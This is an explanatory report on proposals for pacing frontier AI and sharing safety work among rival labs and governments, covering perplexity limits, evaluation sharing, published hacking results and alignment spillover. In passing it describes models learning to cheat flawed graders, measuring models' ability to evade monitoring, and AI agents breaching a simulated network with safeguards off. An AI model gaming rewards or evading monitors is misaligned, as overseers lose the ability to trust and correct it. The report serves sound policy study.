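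On 30 November, the day the second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*) and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did suggest measuring progress by perplexity.

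### Perplexity as a limit

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If a model reads three tokens and, just before each one, gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, the product of these probabilities is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

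Researchers usually take the logarithm and call the result *log-perplexity* or *loss*. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The first model's loss is 1.39 and the second's is 0.69. Developers measure loss after *pretraining*, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before *reinforcement learning*, when it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

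Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The last column below gives the equivalent perplexities, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
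| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

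Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of loss, combined with other measurements, that they will not pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects these monitors to become less dependable (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

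Loss is useful as a yardstick because it is a single number and has remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). But it is difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity, which is calculated from loss. A model that predicts a whole word with probability 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, while a model that splits the word in two and predicts each half with probability 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, even though it predicts the word no better. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text, which they would all have to keep out of their training data.

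### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which set loss beside Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

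| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model built without the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would score terribly on any text that contains a Z.

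The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. If the grading of a programming exercise is flawed, a model can exploit the flaw to earn the reward and so learn to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of such exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

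These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Larsen and colleagues reasonably conclude that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a wider scheme, though they prefer other ways to slow development.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but companies would find them harder to share. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring may reveal how the monitoring works. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

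### Trade secrets and competition law

Anthropic told METR that it made the cuts to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Competitors can therefore learn a trusted outsider's conclusions without seeing the confidential information behind them, but they can't check the reasoning.

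Companies sometimes decide to publish information despite what it reveals to competitors. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would show competitors where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic's reply revealed even more. Its charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

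In each case the companies shared their results but not their methods. In December 2026, for example, they jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A rival can learn from a loss curve that a better model is possible, but not how to train one.

Competition law also limits how AI companies can cooperate. In the United States and the European Union, it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a good motive is not always a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the Court did not accept this as a justification.

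A European case shows more precisely which agreements between competitors may be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to the same companies agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A common format for reporting jailbreaks resembles the filler neck standard. A private agreement to hold back better AI models looks more like the agreement that led to the fine, although the carmakers held back a safety improvement and the AI companies would be holding back a danger.

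Warnings about attacks carry much less legal risk. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law, provided they did not use the exchange to discuss prices or business plans. Warnings about a rival's unreleased capabilities are closer to discussions of business plans, so they need more care.

Companies that want to slow down have two options that are fairly safe legally. Each can set a limit independently, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, or they can ask a government to impose one on all companies. This may be one reason the employees' letter and Amodei's outline are both addressed to government. Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits agreed among companies carries more legal risk unless a government takes part.

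### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics doubt that the leading companies should write the rules at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when it called for a slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay to its next model, according to Parekh. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

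Some rules protect the leaders more than others. Audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic, so they can keep newcomers out unless the law exempts them. A limit on capability would bind the leader first, but it would still spare the leaders an expensive race with each other. If they also chose the measure and the level, they could choose ones that suited them. Downes calls OpenAI's proposal "a fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair about the text, which gives no number, though it is harsh on the principle.

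Others object that the proposals do too little about China. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

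Chinese companies take part in few of these arrangements. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments at the start, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. But all six companies that signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement were American, as were both companies in the cross-evaluation. Amodei leaves coordination with China to governments. Altman and Brockman say that every frontier lab should be willing to put human control first, which would logically include DeepSeek and Alibaba. But if only American companies observed a limit, it would last only until Chinese companies caught up.

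Perplexity might be easier to check for Chinese models than for American ones. When a Chinese company releases the weights of a pretrained model, anyone can measure its loss on a private collection of text. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret, so a Chinese laboratory would have to trust their published curves.

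## The lists compared area by area

The lists overlap most in the areas of AI safety that involve the least research: setting risk thresholds, writing safety standards and reporting incidents. When a list doesn't propose an area for cooperation, it seldom describes the area as unsafe to share. More often it omits the area, or calls for the research without specifying whether competitors should do it together.

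The labels in the table below have these meanings:

- *Shareable*: the authors want rivals to share the work or do it together.
- *Limits*: the authors want this too, but name something to hold back or a condition to meet.
- *Important*: the authors want somebody to do the work, but do not say that rivals should share it.
- *Unsafe*: the authors advise against sharing it.
- *Absent*: the authors do not propose work in the area.
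- *Out of scope*: the authors restrict their subject in a way that excludes the area.

If a source contains both a broad call for sharing and narrower advice about one area, the label for that area is based on the narrower advice. Examples mentioned only in passing don't count. The IDAIS column is based mainly on the Venice and London statements, which are the most detailed. The *Singapore Consensus* column is based on the more cautious of the two editions.

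The last three columns each combine several documents. "Split" means that documents in the same column contradict each other. On military AI, the American column follows Kahl's proposals and the Chinese column follows Sun's. The rivals in the last column are other companies, nearly all American, so that column offers little evidence about sharing with China.

| Area | IDAIS | Oxford-led paper | *Singapore Consensus* | US reports | Chinese proposals | Companies |
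|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds and red lines | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Important | Shareable |
| Safety frameworks and standards | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Limits |
| Incident reporting | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Shareable | Limits |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Important | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
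| Evaluation infrastructure | Absent | Shareable | Important | Absent | Shareable | Absent |
| Verification | Shareable | Limits | Limits | Absent | Shareable | Important |
| Alignment and interpretability | Shareable | Absent | Important | Split | Important | Important |
| Model security | Absent | Limits | Important | Unsafe | Important | Limits |
| Cyber and biological defence | Limits | Absent | Important | Limits | Limits | Limits |
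| Emergency response | Shareable | Absent | Important | Shareable | Shareable | Absent |
| Military AI | Absent | Out of scope | Out of scope | Limits | Limits | Absent |

### Labels that a reader could dispute

The most doubtful label is the one for IDAIS on evaluations. In the London text that Tsinghua AIR published, the signatories want leading AI countries to build "domestic capacity" to test models, which two countries could each do without sharing anything. In Venice, IDAIS wanted AI safety to become "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", which could easily include tests, but wording that broad would make nearly every label in the column Shareable. The narrower Venice proposal was for ways to check a developer's evaluation results, which would not require anyone to publish the tests.

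For alignment, a broad sentence is enough to decide the label. The IDAIS signatories named alignment as a research area in 2023 and wanted safety advances "shared widely", with no exceptions. The Singapore contributors say only that research on managing AI's risks is "often" a mutual interest, and they do not mark any alignment or interpretability method as one, so their label is Important.

The evaluations label for the *Singapore Consensus* is based on the 2025 edition's warning that some elicitation techniques "could be sensitive to share". The 2026 edition dropped that warning and, taken alone, would be labelled Shareable.

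Bucknall and colleagues treat infrastructure as one of the harder areas for cooperation, but the table row covers only infrastructure for testing. They think cooperating on testing infrastructure "would likely not incur these same risks" as sharing the testing methods themselves. A shared computing cluster would get the label Limits.

The Singapore Consensus calls for a more ambitious, *double-blind* arrangement in which the tester cannot access the model's weights and the developer cannot see which tests the tester runs. This would suit rivals who distrust each other, but neither edition marks it as a mutual interest.

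Each list's label for verification depends on what its authors want to protect. Dong wants independent checks "without exposing model weights or trade secrets", and the Venice signatories want much the same. Both describe what the finished method should do, and neither would exclude rivals from any part of the research. Bucknall and colleagues also see dangers in the joint work itself, so their label is Limits. The Singapore contributors name only "certain verification mechanisms". Their section headed "Verification" uses the word in its engineering sense and contains no marked areas.

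The labels make the disagreement over model security look larger than it is. Guest and Williams would withhold the details of how American companies protect their weights. Bucknall and colleagues agree that each company's measures "must remain confidential", but they think countries could write high-level standards together. The Chinese label comes from a workshop that Concordia AI held with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The workshop's summary, *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop*, calls protecting models from theft "important and neglected" but doesn't propose that rivals work on it together.

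China's label for thresholds could also be higher, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published some, but the Chinese government's two conference texts contain none.

### Silence is not a warning

Of the table's 66 labels, 11 are Absent, two are Out of scope and one is Unsafe. The only other advice against cooperating on a whole area is RAND's advice to withhold technical safety methods, which is half of the Split label. Most gaps in the table are therefore not warnings that cooperation would be dangerous.

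Four of the gaps are in the Oxford-led paper's list. They mostly reflect what others had proposed by early 2025. For example, the IDAIS scientists made their detailed proposals on cyber and biological defence a year later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that future research should consider more areas.

Military AI is missing from both lists because it falls outside their scope, and neither group of researchers judged cooperation on it to be unsafe. The Singapore Consensus covers general-purpose AI and excludes policy. Bucknall and colleagues consider only research in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar subjects, which leaves out a promise between two presidents such as the nuclear statement of November 2024. They do cite that statement as a precedent for cooperation, describing it as an agreement to avoid "integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems". The White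 House described a narrower commitment, about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The American reports probably leave out verification because most of them propose topics for early talks in which neither side promises much, so there would be little to verify. The reports would be much less useful to an American official who later wanted an agreement to slow AI development.

### How independent the lists are

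Support for verification passed from one list to the next. IDAIS proposed joint research on verification at its Venice meeting. Bucknall and colleagues then assessed it, partly because a "recent track-II dialogue between Western and Chinese academics" had highlighted it. Their footnote identifies the dialogue as the Venice meeting. Their paper appeared on 17 April 2025, nine days before the Singapore conference. The *Singapore Consensus* cites the paper twice in one paragraph, for the idea of mutual interest and for the list of areas where rivals might cooperate.

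The Oxford group added its own assessment of the risks, in which verification could have rated poorly. It found its other three areas elsewhere, citing the companies' Seoul commitments for protocols, a United Nations advisory body for infrastructure, and joint tests by the American and British institutes for evaluations.

The lists also share authors. Five of the Oxford paper's 22 authors contributed to the first *Singapore Consensus*: Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Saad Siddiqui, Robert Trager and Fazl Barez. Ben Bucknall joined them as a contributor to the second edition. At least six of the eight people on the first edition's planning committee had already signed an IDAIS statement: Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang. At least eight members of the second edition's larger committee, including Andrew Yao and Brian Tse, had also signed one. Bengio and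 Siddiqui worked on all three documents.

These connections extend to work in the other columns. Siddiqui is also the first author of the comparison of American and Chinese policy documents. Scott Singer co-wrote the Oxford paper before publishing an agenda for the talks between Trump and Xi. Dong contributed to the first *Singapore Consensus*. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, through which the companies share warnings, sat on the committee for the second.

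Many of the authors also draw on the *International AI Safety Report*. APO, an Australian library of policy research, lists Bucknall, Singer, Russell and Yao among the names for the report's 2026 edition.

Writers who collect such documents can count one group several times. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) gathers joint statements by Americans and Chinese on AI's dangers. Its examples on safety and security begin with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed, but the next three quotations come from IDAIS. *Civil society*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, supports a campaign for red lines that began in September 2025. It describes a growing "international consensus" and cites IDAIS, the Seoul summit, large technology companies and the *Singapore Consensus*. The governments and companies are separate evidence, but IDAIS and the *Singapore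 Consensus* have mostly the same leading scientists.

Shared authorship does not make a recommendation wrong, and anyone at the Singapore conference could object to the draft. Colleagues also do not always agree. Two RAND employees co-wrote the Oxford paper, but RAND's own report is among the most cautious about technical research.

### Where the authors agree

Because of these connections, IDAIS, the Oxford-led paper and the *Singapore Consensus* are best counted as one source. Four sources then still support incident reporting: the scientists, the American institutes, the Chinese government and the companies. Each has its own reason to want it. For example, a government learns about threats, and a company learns which attacks to expect. Safety frameworks and standards have equally broad support.

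Risk thresholds have slightly less support because the Chinese government's texts omit them. Emergency response has less support among the companies and in the Oxford paper, but nobody objects to it. China's government and the Center for American Progress both propose it, though they agree on little else.

Verification loses the most support. Its remaining supporters are the linked group of scientists and Dong, who had already worked with them. The seven American agendas do not propose it as a topic, and the Chinese government barely mentions it. The argument for developing it jointly may still be sound despite this narrow support.

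The most popular areas also require little of competitors, who would share rules and news but not their methods. The lists' agreement on these areas is therefore weak evidence that competitors could do laboratory research together.

### Three disagreements

Many of the differences in the table arise only because some lists leave out an area. For example, three groups propose work on evaluation infrastructure and three do not mention it, so they have not disagreed. In three areas, however, the groups hold conflicting views about what is safe.

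The row for tests of dangerous capabilities has five "Limits" labels, but the lists set the limit in different places. The Singapore contributors worried in 2025 about techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities. Guest and Williams would withhold tests for offensive abilities altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly tested how each other's public models tend to behave.

The lists' advice varies most on alignment and interpretability. The IDAIS scientists recommend sharing safety advances with everyone, and the Center for American Progress recommends publishing new alignment methods, but RAND advises keeping technical methods from China.

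The lists mostly share the same goal for verification, chips and model security, which is to let rivals check each other's claims without learning each other's secrets. They differ on whether engineers from rival countries can safely build the tools together, because engineers who build such tools also learn how to defeat them.

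## Disagreement over tests of dangerous capabilities

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* calls the assessment of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest. Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the harder areas for rivals to work on together, and Guest and Williams would keep tests for offensive abilities away from China. They disagree partly because "evaluation" can mean anything from a sentence describing a danger to a method for eliciting it from a model. Governments and companies share some parts of their tests and withhold others, but they don't always choose the same parts.

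### What a rival learns from each part

Suppose a British institute wants to know whether a model can break into a bank. Its evaluation has five parts.

| Part | In the bank example | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat description | Who might attack the bank, and what damage they could do | What the British government fears and, if the description is detailed, where British banks are weak |
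| Test questions | The tasks the model must complete, and how testers mark them | Specialist knowledge of hacking, and material for training a model |
| Elicitation technique | The way testers draw out the model's full ability | How to get more out of its own models |
| Score | How often the model succeeded | How strong the model is, and how far ahead or behind the rival is |
| Decision | What the developer or government does about the score | Which precautions the other side considers necessary |

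Threat descriptions become more sensitive as they give more detail about weak points, so the problem grows as tests improve. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own simulated networks, designed around the risks it wants to study. A rival that saw such a network in detail would learn which risks the institute worries about.

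Testers have a second reason to hide their questions. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers, and the institute can no longer use the test. Even close allies therefore have reason to be careful. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that run a test while keeping its data private, which might let a rival use the questions without reading them.

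The technique used to elicit a dangerous capability is the most sensitive part of a test, while the decision about which results count as dangerous is usually the least sensitive. OpenAI, for example, publishes the conditions under which it rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical". One is that the model can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A competitor can adopt that threshold without learning how OpenAI tests for it.

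### Joint tests by government institutes

The most extensive sharing so far has been among government AI safety institutes. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, held its first joint exercise in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The nine participants in the second exercise were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

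The same nine took part in the third exercise, this time testing AI agents. They published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the main figures.

| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
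| Leader | Singapore | Britain |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office |
| Models | Two agents, one open-weight and one closed; two other models as judges | Two open-source models |
| Tasks | About 1,500, in nine languages | Two public benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode |
| Results | In English, agents behaved safely about 40% of the time; the best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other | Doubling the amount of text an agent could use barely helped; software faults affected 13–40% of the tasks that agents failed |

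In one kind of task, a user asks an agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves that message out or asks the user what to do. Safe behaviour was much rarer than in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversations, where the best rates were about 99%. UK AISI warns that the comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and topics.

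The participants also wanted to know whether a model could replace the people who mark the tests. The two models tried as judges disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on them would tend to overestimate how safe agents are. Any government can use this finding, and it doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.

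The participants shared their methods extensively. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that France contributed an existing set of tasks, Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, and Singapore ran the main tests and gave the others its marking guides. Several institutes translated tasks and marked the answers in their own languages. For the hacking tests, five institutes split the work of analysing the records of what the agents had done.

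The institutes avoided most of the dangers in the table of five parts. Nearly all the questions were already public, and a test that anyone can download has no secrets left to protect, even if it measures hacking ability. The tools the agents used in the fraud and leakage tests only simulated real ones. The institutes also did not name the models, so the scores did not show which company was ahead.

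This is good evidence that governments can develop testing methods together, but the participants were mostly friendly governments, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The exercises also examined fairly ordinary risks. Korea and Singapore later tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer service tasks and found that an agent could finish its task correctly and still mishandle private data, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. A company in Beijing would probably find this result useful, and the two institutes would lose very little by sharing it. Tests for bioweapon skills would be much harder to share.

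### Publishing a dangerous score

Unlike the network, Britain's institute named the models and published an alarming result on 1 December 2026. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

The institute spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

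| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against use in hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Despite these limits, the institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold.

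Publication gave defenders useful information. The cost figure suggests that cost will not deter many attackers. The comparison over time is probably more valuable. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. A company that planned to improve its security over five years now has reason to hurry. The NCSC issued its own warning the same day, advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install software fixes quickly, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

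Criminals also learned which models are worth stealing or misusing. But the network was a simulation, so its weaknesses do not give them a way into any particular company. Testers who look for unknown flaws in real products have to be more careful, because a full account of a successful test could help someone attack those products before their makers fix the flaws.

The warning was less useful because it came late. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but the public did not learn the results until about two weeks after OpenAI launched it. Warning other governments earlier might have helped them prepare, but it would also have revealed to them what an unreleased American model could do.

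### Announcing a finding without the method

Four days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery they could not describe as freely. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

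The two companies named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They recommended switching to the newer *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers and which use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

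A rival that reads the statement still learns that the weaknesses exist and that two teams found them with AI, so a search is likely to succeed. The companies also narrowed the search by saying which standards are unaffected. They may have kept the exact dates secret partly because the dates would have shown roughly when their models became capable of such discoveries.

The companies justify looking for such weaknesses, and warning people about them, by saying that other laboratories could find them too. If a Chinese laboratory was already close to finding them, the announcement did little harm and gave defenders more time, but if nobody else was close, it may have prompted others to start looking. The companies can't know which is true, and their statement mentions consulting only one government about when to make the announcement, although people outside the United States also rely on internet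 cryptography.

### Whether a warning is useful without its method

A defender mainly needs a remedy. A bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing how to break the old kind, and organisations can likewise follow the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result without knowing how to carry out an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency had already reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Against such attacks, organisations gain more from following familiar advice than from reading a rival's test methods.

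Some evidence suggests that people act on general warnings. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued fixes at record rates. But AI was also helping them find more flaws, so they might have issued many of those fixes without the warning.

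Vague warnings can cause confusion, however. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the cryptographic discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that protects bitcoin. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Naming the affected algorithms would have reassured some people, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

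Another AI developer needs more than a defender does. Suppose Alibaba wants to know whether its next model could find the same weaknesses. Alibaba can learn from the joint statement that this is worth checking, but the statement includes no test to run. A trusted outsider could help by running the test and reporting only the score. The outsider can test open-weight models without the developer's help. UK AISI has already tested the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 70 of the institute's own hacking tasks and found that it performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

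A rival government also needs a reason to believe the warning. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid. That should reassure British companies, but officials in Beijing can't check the claim without the method, and they may suspect that the two allies are exaggerating a danger or hiding a worse one.

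### Whether a score gives a rival a target

Besides the risk that a test will guide someone building a dangerous model, Bucknall and colleagues describe *benchmark-chasing*, in which developers work to raise their scores on a difficult test because it exists. Both problems depend mostly on access to the test. Engineers who can run it every week can see which changes to a model help, while those who know only that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 can see that the goal is achievable but can't measure their own progress.

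More detailed scores give rivals slightly more information. The security company Irregular publishes success rates by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one set, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest. A rival could use these rates to judge where American models still struggle, but it would have to invent its own challenges to catch up.

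Giving developers a target may not improve models' hacking skills much anyway. The British institute thinks these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater independence, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Every leading developer is already pursuing both because customers pay for them. A published score is more likely to do harm by making governments race faster. The four-month gap for GLM-5.2 might have that effect in either country.

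### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could measure how much each part of an evaluation helps a rival. They might give several teams the same model and ask them to improve it at a harmless but difficult skill, such as planning the manufacture of a dye. One team would receive only another model's score, a second would also get the test questions, and a third would get the elicitation technique as well. If the first team did no better than a team that received nothing, governments could publish scores with more confidence. If the third team did much better than the second, the result would firmly support the warning in the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*.

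Testing institutes could also check for benchmark-chasing by keeping two sets of questions on the same skill, one public and one secret. If models improved much faster on the public set, developers would probably be optimizing for it or training on its questions.

The cryptographic discoveries could serve as a natural experiment if Anthropic and OpenAI eventually publish the dates they are now withholding. If other laboratories found the same weaknesses within a few months, secrecy about the method gave defenders little extra time, and the early warning was valuable. If nobody else finds them for years, the secrecy probably mattered more. It would still be hard to tell whether a laboratory found the weaknesses independently or started looking because of the announcement.

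Evidence about hacking may not apply to biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of a warning, whereas a government warned about an engineered virus might need months to produce a vaccine. Defenders can therefore do less right away with a biological warning, even if it reveals just as little to an attacker.

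## Disagreement over alignment and interpretability methods

A government can warn a rival about a danger without sharing the test that revealed it. Alignment and interpretability research is harder to separate in this way, because the method itself is usually what a rival would want. The IDAIS scientists would share such methods widely. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for them but does not mark any as an area of mutual interest. RAND would keep them from China for fear of strengthening Chinese models.

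Much of the disagreement is about how much alignment and interpretability research also improves AI capabilities. The usual meaning of "alignment" makes some improvement likely. Tegmark and colleagues point out that scientists don't know what goals today's models have, if any, so in practice most alignment research tries to make AI behave as intended. People intend a programming assistant to write working code, so by this definition an assistant that writes better code is better aligned.

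### How a safety method makes a model more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. A newly pretrained model only continues text. If someone asks it how to treat a burn, it may reply with more questions about burns, because many web pages contain lists of similar questions. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

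People mark down answers that are dangerous, but also those that are wrong, vague or off topic. The reward model combines these judgments into a single score, so training on it makes a language model both safer and more helpful. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A company short of chips would therefore value this method highly.

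Safety research can also help a rival without making its models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers could use safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that alignment problems may slow AI progress, because developers can't effectively automate research with systems they can't control. A Chinese laboratory that solved those problems could automate more of its research, even if its models' test scores stayed the same.

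### Measuring the spillover

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put these in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread. They then found PC₁, the weighting of the tests that best separates the models, and gave each model i a single score:

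capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The models' ranking on each safety test was compared with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
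| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
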